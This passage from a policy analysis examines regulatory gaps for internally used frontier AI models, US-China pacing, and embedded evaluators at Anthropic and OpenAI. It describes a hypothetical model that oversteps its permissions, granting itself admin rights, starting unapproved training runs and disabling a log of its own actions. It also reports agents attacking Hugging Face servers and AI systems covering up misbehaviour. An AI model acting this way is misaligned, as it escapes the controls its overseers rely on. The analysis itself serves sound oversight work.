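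Xiang describes the plan accurately, and Amodei has a reason for it. He told ChinaTalk in an earlier interview that if neither the United States nor China were ahead, there would be "basically nothing preventing both sides" from pushing on. A lead gives the country in front time to be careful. The Decoder reports that in Anthropic's hopeful scenario for 2028, tighter controls on chips and distillation give the United States a lead of 12 to 24 months. That is about the extra year or two that Amodei wants for alignment, so export controls are essential to his plan. But the plan requires China to accept being one or two years behind and then to cooperate, and it is hard to see why any government would.

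China has its own safety policy. It updated its framework for governing AI on 14 September, and that month Xi Jinping told the BRICS summit in New Delhi that countries should encourage open-source AI, and mentioned a proposed global pact on governing it. The Chinese government did not offer to slow down in either the framework or the speech, and has rejected doing so. The new US-China dialogue that Bessent described in November covered testing models and communicating about serious incidents but, as ChinaTechNews' *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes, included no commitment to slow AI development.

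Bessent may well be right that China won't pause, but China's anger in September is poor evidence of that, because it was responding to a plan designed to keep it behind. Trump has ruled out slowing down on any terms, so nobody knows how China would respond to an American offer for both countries to stop.

### How much safety work remains

Much of the disagreement is about how long it would take to make very capable AI safe. Suppose, for illustration, that dangerously capable AI is two years away at full speed. If the safety work will take four years, developers can go no faster than half speed if they are to finish it in time. In general, the fastest they can go, as a fraction of full speed, is two divided by the number of years the safety work needs.

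| Safety work still needed | Fastest safe speed | Whose view this resembles |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years or less | Full speed | People who would carry on because they expect safety to keep up |
| 4 years | Half speed | Amodei, with his extra year or two |
| 10 years | One-fifth speed | Lifland, who thinks many years are necessary |
| No known method | Zero | Yudkowsky and Soares |

Trump and Huang don't fit in the table because they reject its premise that dangerous AI is two years away. Bessent, by contrast, could accept the last row and still want to carry on if he believed that China would build the same thing anyway and that being second would be worse than being first.

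The table also assumes that the pace of safety research does not depend on how quickly AI models improve. If some of that research requires more capable models, a slowdown would delay it and a halt would prevent it. The case for stopping therefore depends on most of the remaining work being possible with existing models or by some other method. Amodei's extra time would also be worth little unless a good deal of the work can be done this way. If Anthropic publishes what its safety staff achieve while its next model is on hold, outsiders will have a first indication of how much researchers can do without a stronger model.

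## What present laws and agreements leave uncovered

No one can make an AI company slow down unless somebody outside it knows what it is doing. But most laws on advanced AI apply mainly when a company releases a model. A hypothetical case shows how much they cover before release.

A Californian company finishes training a model on 1 December 2026 and decides not to release it. From January the model runs most of the company's research, picking experiments, writing code and starting training runs. By the end of March it has exceeded its permissions eleven times. Among other things, it has given itself administrator rights over a shared software library, started two unapproved training runs, and switched off a log of its own actions. Staff notice each incident and correct it within a day. Nobody is hurt, and nothing leaves the company's computers. The company's older models have customers in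 New York, Illinois and the European Union.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act carries the heaviest fines of any law discussed here, but it may not apply to a model that a company uses only internally. Its duties for the most capable models begin when a company places a model on the EU market. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, argue that internal use can count as placing a model on the market. Under the Act, a company can put an AI system into service "for own use", and the Act's preamble treats a model inside such a system as placed on the market. The Act exempts systems built solely for scientific research, but Kwon and Casper think this exemption doesn't cover speeding up the development of a commercial product. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) treats the question as open. Kwon and Casper's argument also concerns use inside the EU,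 so the Act might not apply to a company whose researchers all work in California.

If the Act does apply, the company has to report "serious incidents" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that regulates AI. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* explains that lawmakers wrote the definition of these incidents for finished AI products and never adapted it to models. The definition covers deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of fundamental rights. None of the eleven events fits it. The Commission's guidelines and the EU's code of practice add serious cybersecurity breaches, such as a model copying itself out of a secure environment. But neither document is binding, and the company could argue that a model that stayed on the company's computers breached nothing.

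OpenAI reported the Hugging Face break-in to the AI Office. LawAI thinks the duty to report it arose most naturally from the involvement of GPT-5.6 Sol, the public model that ran a small share of the agents, and that the unreleased model behind most of the attack could not have triggered the duty on its own. OpenAI did not report a May incident in which its agents flooded RubyGems, a public library of software, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. The hypothetical company's incident involves only an unreleased model and did much less damage.

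The Act also lets the Commission demand documents, evaluate a model and require a company to withdraw it from the market. Withdrawal would achieve nothing here because the model was never for sale.

### Three American states

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. These two laws address internal use of AI models more explicitly than the other rules Kwon and Casper studied. Both require large developers to publish safety frameworks that cover the risk of a model "circumventing oversight mechanisms". Developers must also review their risk assessments before using a model "extensively internally", and send the state a confidential quarterly summary of the risks from internal use. Neither law defines "extensively", but using a model to run most of a company's research surely qualifies.

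California's Office of Emergency Services would therefore receive a summary covering the first months of the year. But the developer only has to summarise the assessments it chose to make, and LawAI points out that it can therefore tell the state less by assessing less carefully. Neither state can check the summary against the developer's data.

The eleven events would probably not require a separate incident report. California recognises four kinds of "critical safety incident", and loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. The switched-off log comes closest to another kind, in which a model deceives its developer to get round controls, but this counts only if the behaviour shows "materially increased catastrophic risk", which the company judges for itself. A company that decides to report has 15 days to do so in California and 72 hours in New York. LawAI considers California's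 reports too thin, because they need only include the date of the incident, the reason it counts, whether the model was in use inside the company, and a brief description of what happened.

California's incident rules also apply only to models trained with more than 10^26 calculations. Public data don't show whether the unreleased model in the Hugging Face attack exceeded that threshold. LawAI expects models below the threshold to surpass today's best models before long.

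New York also requires developers to register with its Department of Financial Services, which identifies them to the state but does not disclose what they run internally.

Illinois' SB 315 adds outside audits to similar reporting rules. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, notes that companies pay their own auditors, and that the law sets vague standards and gives the state no explicit power to write more detailed ones. He expects auditors to compete to cause their customers the least trouble. An auditor might well find the eleven events in the company's records, but a company that disliked the findings could look for a more lenient auditor next time.

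A worried employee could go to the authorities instead. SB 53 protects staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents, so it may not cover an engineer who happens to notice an unapproved training run. RAISE has no equivalent protection.

### Voluntary promises, Britain and China

On 29 September Donald Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called it "morally binding", NDTV Profit reported, but nobody can enforce it in court. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), a Greek news report, says Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, welcomed the accord but warned that one company breaking its voluntary commitments is enough to endanger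 the public.

Britain has no law on frontier AI, and AISI tests models with the companies' consent. Only China and the EU required incident reports for general-purpose AI in July 2025, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). But China's 2023 rules on generative AI exempt companies that develop and use it without offering it to the public, although the government has other ways to stop them.

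| Regime | Who must be told | Who may inspect | Who can order a halt | In effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | AI Office, if the Act covers the model and the events count as serious | The Commission, if the Act covers the model | The Commission can require withdrawal from the market; its power over internal use is doubtful | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 |
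| California SB 53 | Office of Emergency Services, by quarterly summary; incident report unlikely | Nobody under this law | Nobody under this law | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Department of Financial Services, by quarterly summary; incident report unlikely | Nobody under this law | Nobody under this law | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Much as in California | An auditor whom the company pays | Nobody under its reporting and audit rules | Audits not yet in effect in July 2026 |
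| White House accord | No legal duty | An external auditor, by consent | Nobody | Signed 29 September 2026 |
| UK | No legal duty | AISI, by consent | Nobody under an AI law | No frontier AI law |
| China, 2023 generative AI rules | No duty if the public cannot use the model | Nobody under these rules | Nobody under these rules | August 2023 |

The maximum fines differ widely. The EU can fine a company 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. California's limit is $1 million per violation, and New York's is $1 million for the first and $3 million for each later one. For a company with $70 billion in annual revenue, the EU's maximum would be $2.1 billion, while $1 million is about seven and a half minutes' revenue. These fines apply only if the company breaks a rule, and it may not break one if it files its summaries on time and follows its own published framework.

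### Seeing and stopping internal work

Kwon and Casper describe a circular problem. A regulator can usually demand information only from a company that the law covers, but whether the law covers it depends on what it is running internally, which the regulator doesn't know. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill proposed in September 2025, illustrates this. It would let the Department of Energy demand a developer's code, training data and model weights, but the department would first have to know which developers to ask. The bill's ban on deployment without compliance would apply only once a model left the developer's custody.

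A released model also gives regulators a fixed version to examine, whereas a company can change an internal one daily. Kwon and Casper imagine a system that a company assesses in January, then adjusts and connects to new tools throughout February. By March the system may be far more capable, yet the company can call each change too small to report.

Outsiders can detect some AI systems without a company's help. Bollinger and colleagues think the most reliable way is to monitor network traffic to the few cloud providers that run the most capable models, because an agent has to contact one of them at every step of its reasoning. This could reveal an agent at large, but not the hypothetical model, which runs on its developer's own machines and has contacted nobody outside.

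Even a government that knew everything about the work would struggle to find a lawful way to stop it. The June ban on Anthropic's Fable 5 forbade access by foreign nationals, which in practice forced Anthropic to withdraw the model from the public. Bullock criticises the ban as an improvised use of powers not designed for AI, with no fair procedure for the company. A similar order might bar the hypothetical company's foreign researchers from using its model, but it would not obviously stop the model from working for everyone else.

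### Deadlines and emergency plans

The July agents spread through Hugging Face's servers in less than 13 hours. A report filed at New York's 72-hour deadline would have come too late to help, and so would one filed at the 24-hour deadline that both states set when death or serious injury is imminent. The delay can be much longer, because a company has to notice an incident before it can report it. OpenAI didn't realise what its agents had done until nine days after they entered the servers.

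Quarterly summaries have a similar weakness if AI research starts to speed itself up. In Chan and colleagues' worked example, the ninth doubling of software quality takes about two weeks. At that speed, software would improve 64-fold between summaries.

Chan and colleagues want governments to write emergency plans before they need them, including one for a loss of control. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they would respond to critical incidents, but those plans are for the company's staff. A government's plan would have to settle who may call the data centre, whether the operator can pause the research without cutting off the company's customers, and who decides when the work may restart. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments, data centre operators and AI companies develop ways to pause specific research workloads, and that governments rehearse an intelligence explosion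 in war games. They also warn that a badly designed power could let a government slow every company except a favoured one. A published procedure with a right of appeal would reduce that danger, and would be much easier to write before an emergency than during one.

### What companies could report

Chan and colleagues want companies to send standard indicators to governments and outside auditors. Some would show whether an intelligence explosion had begun, such as the share of research contributions that AI systems make and how quickly algorithms become more efficient. To support oversight, companies would also have to report how they decide to use AI more widely in research, which important decisions it influences, who supervises it, and what has gone wrong.

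*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes more detailed measures, including the share of the research budget spent on computing and other capital instead of people, how researchers spend their time, and how often AI systems try to subvert the work. In the hypothetical company, the budget would have shifted sharply towards computing in January, and the eleven events would probably count as attempts at subversion.

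Another proposed measure would test the company's own monitoring. Staff would direct an AI system to sabotage some experiments and see whether anyone notices. The results would help a regulator estimate how many breaches went undetected beyond the eleven known ones. If the monitors caught only 10 of 20 planted acts of sabotage, the eleven might be about half of the true total. This estimate assumes that real breaches are as easy to catch as planted ones.

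*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) identifies two weaknesses in these proposals. First, the sabotage test mainly shows whether automated monitors work. It reveals little about whether people still understand the research, as the forty researchers in the earlier example no longer did. Second, nobody has proposed a level at which any of the indicators should trigger action, so a regulator could receive thorough reports every quarter and still have no agreed reason to intervene. Anthropic publishes some related figures, also without such a threshold.

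Two American groups have turned the idea of regular reports into proposals for law. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, would have companies file confidential reports on automated AI research with the federal government every quarter and disclose important changes within four business days. LawAI has drafted changes to SB 53, which California's government is reviewing under an executive order that specifically mentions loss of control. LawAI would make a company report whenever a model circumvents its developer's controls, whether or not anyone gets hurt. It would also:

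- cover all of a developer's general-purpose models, including those still in training;
- require reasonable procedures for detecting incidents, so that companies can't avoid reports by not looking;
- let the state add new kinds of incident without waiting for a new law;
- let the state demand records and testimony, and examine the systems with outside experts.

Under these rules the company would have to report most or all of the eleven events. The state could then investigate, but it still couldn't order the company to stop.

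### Amodei's five elements

In his November essay, Amodei goes further on that point and says he wants federal law to contain at least five elements. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), Common Dreams and InfoCom all summarise them. The last column applies them to the hypothetical case.

| Element | What the law would require | What would change in the case |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | An assessment before a company trains a new frontier model or uses it internally | The company would have to assess the risks before January |
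| Testing and auditing | Tests by government agencies or licensed outsiders, and government power to block release, training or internal use | Officials could stop the model from doing research |
| Embedded evaluators | Outsiders with employee-like access | Somebody outside could learn of the breaches as they happened |
| Speed limit | A wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model helps to improve later ones | Research would start between 30 January and 1 March |
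| Pacing | Power to block training or use if capabilities pass set limits without matching safeguards | Officials could hold up the next model |

Anthropic plans to try a 14-day wait on its own models, less than a quarter of the shortest period Amodei wants in law. A waiting period also needs a definite starting point. If a company keeps adjusting an internal model, it can argue that the latest version is only a small change to one that has already completed the waiting period. Lawmakers would have to define how much change makes a new model, which existing laws leave to the companies.

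thezvi supports the first two elements but doubts that they would constrain a company that wanted to evade them. Anthropic itself wrote one safety framework to comply with SB 53 and kept a separate one for its actual policy. If a company as keen on regulation as Anthropic does this, a reluctant one could presumably satisfy the law with a document that means very little. Bullock thinks xAI already does, and describes its SB 53 framework as "barebones".

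Hot Air, a conservative website, objects that the outside testers would come from the same movement as Anthropic, and that some depend on money from people connected to the company. It infers that Amodei wants to control his rivals. That inference is weak because his plan would also let the government block Anthropic's models, but the conflict of interest is worth preventing. A federal draft from June would have required rules on auditors' funding and conflicts of interest, and licences that the government could revoke. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the proposals met "a chilly reception" outside Anthropic.

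### The federal bill in December 2026

That June draft was the Great American AI Act, by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. It combined regular audits by licensed outsiders with transparency and incident reporting rules much like California's. Bullock called it the best federal attempt so far but thought Congress shouldn't pass it as written. A developer would face penalties for refusing to hire an auditor or hand over records, but perhaps not for ignoring the auditor's recommendations. The draft also protected only employees who reported a violation of federal law. In the hypothetical case, an engineer who told the government about the eleven events could lose her job, because the company's conduct may have been legal.

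On 23 July the two introduced a successor, the FRONTIER Act, which covers only developers that train models with more than 10^26 calculations. On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a revised version, but the full text was still unreleased ten days later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Obernolte hoped the House would pass the bill before the new Congress met on 3 January 2027, according to the Russian newspaper Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026). The bill would give CAISI, the federal centre for AI standards, $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029.

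Democrats will then control both chambers, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). That makes a stronger bill more likely to get a hearing but doesn't guarantee a law, because most bills need 60 votes in the Senate and Trump can veto what passes. As of the roundup, Democrats also hadn't agreed which committees would handle AI. Lau and colleagues think the states may move faster.

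### Whether federal law should override the states

The main dispute over the bill is about preemption, where a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. The July version would have barred states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. These are the duties that might reveal the hypothetical company's internal work. If Congress passed that version, California probably couldn't adopt LawAI's main changes to SB 53. Trahan's outline would make the federal rules a minimum, so state laws offering more protection would remain in force.

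Technology companies want one set of rules. Matt Schruers, head of their trade group CCIA, argued at a debate on 1 December that conflicting state laws are hardest on small businesses and could drive some services out of certain states. He gave the example of states that require websites to verify users' ages while restricting the personal data they need to do it, according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026). CCIA also estimates that federal preemption of state laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. Most of that would be extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, and the estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions.

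The argument about small businesses is weak here because laws on frontier models apply to only a handful of very large developers, and the three states' reporting rules are already nearly identical. Bullock makes a better case for federal rules. He argues that only the federal government has the expertise to run a technical audit programme, and that it should start now because building one will take years. But that is a reason to pass a federal law, and one that set only minimum standards would build the same expertise.

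At the same debate, Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, criticised a proposal to override state laws for three years. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he said. He would have the states handle risks such as fraud and harm to children, and the federal government handle catastrophic ones. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* proposes a similar division but would let states keep all their powers until a strong federal law takes effect. Rubenstein (2026) argues in *The Myth of Inevitability* that states may even have a moral duty to act if Congress doesn't. Amodei also wants federal minimum standards that states could exceed in most areas.

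Under a floor, courts would still have to make some hard comparisons. For example, one law might require reports of every breach of a developer's controls within 15 days, while another requires reports of serious breaches only, but within 72 hours. It isn't clear which protects people more.

The Trump administration has also tried to restrict state AI laws without Congress. An executive order of December 2025 created a Justice Department task force to challenge them in court, and in July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement that federal rules already override some of them. The privacy group EPIC replied that only Congress can override state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year ban on state AI laws, so Congress has so far been unwilling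 to override them without replacing them.

### Liability

Amodei and thezvi want a company to be liable for harm it causes by failing to take reasonable care, even if it complied with every safety rule. If compliance were a complete defence, a company would have little reason to do more than the law demanded, and the law will often be out of date. But lawsuits wouldn't help in the hypothetical case, because nobody was harmed and so nobody could sue. The company could keep using the model until somebody was harmed.

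Liability can also discourage companies from reporting their own mistakes, since a report may become evidence against them. LawAI suggests that the EU could protect companies that report an incident from sanctions, as aviation authorities do. Lawmakers could waive fines for companies that report promptly and still let victims claim compensation. The protection would have to depend on the company fixing the problem, or a company could avoid sanctions by repeatedly reporting a problem it never fixed.

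## Inspectors inside AI companies

An embedded evaluator at the hypothetical company would have had a good chance of learning about its eleven breaches, even though the company probably had no duty to report them. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to give embedded evaluators employee-like access. By December, each had signed agreements with several evaluators, on very different terms.

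### What an evaluator does

Amodei wants evaluators to check whether a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help judge the alignment of finished models and the training that produces them. At the hypothetical company, an evaluator might start her day by reading the previous night's alerts, one of which shows that the model gave itself administrator rights over a software library. She reads the model's reasoning, asks the engineer on duty whether this has happened before, and looks for training tasks that might have rewarded it. If the engineer says he has fixed the fault, she can repeat the task to check. Within a few weeks she would know whether the event was part of a pattern, which the state might never learn from a quarterly summary.

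METR's arrangement with Anthropic comes closest to this. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on alignment.

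METR publishes its own conclusions. Anthropic can't veto them, but it can redact information in a few narrowly defined categories. METR may say publicly that it disagrees with a redaction, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, by the nonprofit research lab Transluce, describes how the lab's disputes with OpenAI are handled. A dispute goes first to a contact at the company, then to its executives and to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can also approach the committee directly. If the committee sides with the company, Transluce can only tell the public what OpenAI refused and how the refusal affected the lab's conclusions.

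### What the companies promised and what they allowed

Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei wrote in September that evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI soon endorsed "editorial independence". But two people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* said that, as of 5 October, both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI denied wanting to approve the full text of reports. One of the two people said that Anthropic's position appeared to have changed by 8 October.

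A week later Anthropic announced three tiers of access for evaluators. Those in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need permission to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without permission, subject to redactions. Only METR is in the top tier, which adds employee-like access.

OpenAI named four assessors on 16 November in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. This is how the known terms at the two companies compare:

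| Evaluator | What it examines | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| METR, at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | No access to model architecture |
| SecureBio, at Anthropic | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report | Needs approval to publish |
| Apollo Research, at OpenAI | Whether models try to subvert safeguards, and whether OpenAI could tell | Needs OpenAI's agreement to question staff who are not on an approved list |
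| METR, at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than METR had proposed |
| Transluce, at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Can't publish results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire, at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

Apollo Research's project is the most ambitious of the four at OpenAI. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says six of the organization's staff will spend four months examining training, testing and internal use. Transluce's project will last six weeks, starting in early December. Transluce will see the written reasoning of a handful of models, including at least one that the public can't use, and hopes to return in early 2027 for a broader assessment.

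Transluce itself says that this isn't comparable to an employee's access. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, points out that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She told NPR that employees "help you find your blind spots" (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI answered that it expects to deepen these relationships, that the industry has no standards for embedded evaluation yet, and that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the approved list.

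In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi raises a more basic objection, that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which is the first job on Amodei's list. The projects are useful research, but so far no one is carrying out the general inspection that Altman's promise implied. Anthropic has come much closer with METR, but thezvi argues in a separate commentary that neither company gives full employee-like access, because both have intellectual property to protect.

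### Nuclear plants and banks

Supporters of embedded evaluators often cite two existing systems of inspection. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) stations resident inspectors at nuclear power plants. Its regulations require plants to give inspectors office space and the same immediate access that regular employees have, and forbid workers from warning each other that an inspector has arrived. An inspector can't personally shut down a reactor, but the commission can suspend or revoke the plant's licence. In 1987 it ordered the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to shut down because operators had been sleeping on duty, even though there had been no accident.

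Amodei compares inspecting AI companies to supervising banks. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, keeps examiners at the largest ones. By law they can examine all of a bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. The OCC can order a bank to stop an unsafe practice, fine it, or remove its managers.

AI evaluators have none of these powers. They get inside only if the company agrees, nobody has to answer their questions, and no agency will issue an order if they find something alarming. Frontier developers don't need a licence to train a model, so no regulator could take one away. Evaluators also lack the detailed technical rules that nuclear inspectors check plants against, and mostly have to check a company against its own promises.

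Inspectors may not use the legal powers they have. In 2017 the OCC, a US bank regulator, reviewed its supervision of Wells Fargo, whose staff had opened large numbers of accounts without customers' permission. The review found that examiners had known in 2010 of about 700 whistleblower complaints about sales targets and had not followed them up properly. The OCC didn't fine the bank over the accounts until 2016.

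### How much an audit can establish

Audits also differ in how much they can prove. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels, which depend mainly on how far the auditor has to trust the company. Some of these researchers work for METR, Apollo and Transluce, which would get more work if companies adopted the paper's recommendations. The paper calls its cost estimates loose and very uncertain.

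| Level | What the auditor relies on | What the auditor could still miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Largely the company's own statements, plus a few weeks of tests | Any deliberate concealment, and gaps between documents and practice | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2 | Mainly direct evidence, gathered over months | Problems outside the sample, secret training runs, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
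| AAL-3 | Continuous access to all the company's activities, over several years | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself, or tampered hardware | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks, independent teams and surprise inspections | Completely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level for all frontier AI and the second, in the near term, for the companies closest to the state of the art. In January 2026 they thought the third might be possible by early 2027 and the fourth by late 2027, if significant investment began soon. They also want audit findings to expire automatically when the facts behind them change, because an accurate audit can become misleading within days or weeks.

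By these definitions, METR's work at Anthropic looks most like the second level, at least in the areas it reaches. Transluce's six weeks look more like the first, although it will see more private material than that level usually involves. A second-level audit can detect negligence like that which made the Hugging Face break-in much worse, but it can't rule out that a company is hiding something. It would probably find the hypothetical company's eleven breaches if staff had recorded them honestly and they fell within the sample.

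### Who pays, and who lets the inspectors in

Several million dollars a year is very little for a frontier developer. OpenAI's reported revenue is nearly $70 billion, so $5 million would be less than 0.01% of it. But an evaluator that depends on the company's money has a reason to please it.

The consulting company Accenture has the most obvious conflict of interest. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) confirms that Accenture is one of its evaluators, and Reuters reports that Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will do the work. In September, Anthropic and Accenture had not yet settled what Faculty could see or how it would report. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic will fund the work directly, and the two companies have run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025. Each expects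 to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years.

Anthropic says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they examine and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is probably too large to depend on Anthropic, but it has a partnership to protect. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess, a standard Accenture would not meet. Brundage and colleagues would also rule out payment by the inspected company from the third level up.

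Most of the nonprofits avoid this problem. OpenAI covers Transluce's computing, equipment and workspace but doesn't pay it. METR took no money from Anthropic for its study of AI research there, though it accepted free tokens, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR announced in August that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, so losing a company's goodwill would not threaten its finances.

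Critics challenge METR's independence on grounds other than money, too. They object that the companies choose their own evaluators, and Hot Air has argued that outside testers belong to the same movement as Anthropic. METR's best defence is its published work. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. An evaluator that only wanted to please the company would hardly have published that finding. But the review doesn't answer the complaint about shared views, and a company that tires of such reviews can choose not to invite the evaluator back.

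Dependence on access can also affect the company's own staff. In October OpenAI fired three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were really fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak to outsiders. OpenAI disputes this account. Whoever is right, the firings may well discourage other employees from reporting problems. Under its agreement with OpenAI, Apollo must involve the company before discussing anything substantial with an employee who comes forward but isn't on the approved list.

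Nuclear plants and banks pay most of the cost of their own supervision through compulsory fees to an agency that chooses the inspectors. A similar fee on frontier AI developers could fund evaluators without letting the companies pick them.

### Trade secrets

The information that best shows how dangerous a model is may also show rivals how to build one. The clearest example is METR's heavily redacted study of how AI speeds up research at Anthropic. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said that publishing the causes of the speed-up could give other companies "a roadmap" for going faster (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). He also said that the study began well before Anthropic promised to embed evaluators and is separate from that promise.

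His argument is a reasonable case for keeping the material from the public, but a much weaker one for keeping it from a government that could protect it. Transluce's full findings will go to the safety committee of OpenAI's foundation, but neither the public nor any regulator is certain to see them. Since Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models, the public report will leave out the kind of model behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

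The companies have some reason to worry about leaks. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key it used to access public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they got nothing sensitive. The companies have discussed having their own employees watch evaluators at work, and barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Having employees watch would discourage staff from speaking freely. Brundage and colleagues suggest instead borrowing a practice from company mergers, in which a small team examines confidential files in a closed environment and stays out of any decision where that knowledge would create a conflict.

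According to thezvi, Apollo also can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can say so. OpenAI can't demand a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable.

### Too few people

"Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," says Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He thinks the comparison with bank examiners works against Anthropic, because large banks are examined by whole teams using procedures developed over decades. Anthropic has about 30,000 agents, or about 5,000 for each of the six METR employees now inside the company.

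Small teams can still find important faults. In March one METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its agents and discovered several new vulnerabilities. Krell says two auditors will find real problems in the areas they reach, but he calls the rest "sampling error dressed up as assurance" because nobody has time to examine it.

Evaluators can delegate much of the reading to AI, but the AI analysts that METR and Redwood used after the Hugging Face attack were often unreliable. Such analysts also depend on records that the agents under investigation may have altered. METR warned in October that AI systems could cover up their own misbehaviour, and said companies should give the tools that record it the same protection as critical security systems.

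Companies can't quickly end the shortage of inspectors by hiring, because most of the people best qualified to inspect a frontier developer work for one. Brundage and colleagues want a waiting period before anyone moves between the industry and auditing. This would protect independence but make the shortage worse at first. A rule against working at two companies at once would have the same effect, since METR is now an evaluator at both Anthropic and OpenAI.

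### No power to halt

METR's disagreement with Anthropic about the early warning threshold also shows how little an evaluator can do. It concerned models from 15 July, but METR published its review almost four months later, on 5 November, and nobody had to stop or change anything as a result. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for assessors include time to fix problems before findings are published. This delay is sensible for a security flaw that criminals could use, but in a dispute about whether a model is safe enough to run, it would give the company more time to keep running it.

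Evaluators inside an AI company can currently embarrass it but can't stop it. They don't need the power to halt anything themselves if they can report to someone who has it, as nuclear inspectors report to a commission that does. The federal law that Amodei wants would include both embedded evaluators and a power to block training or internal use. For inspections to work as they do at a nuclear plant, the law would also have to let an evaluator who found something dangerous report it directly to an official with the power to act.

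### Whether inspectors would have caught the July agents

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing finished models could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the behaviour arose much earlier in development. It concludes that outside testers need the same access as employees. Apollo's business is providing such testers, but the facts support its argument about finished models. OpenAI never meant to release the research model behind most of the attack, so a test before release might never have happened.

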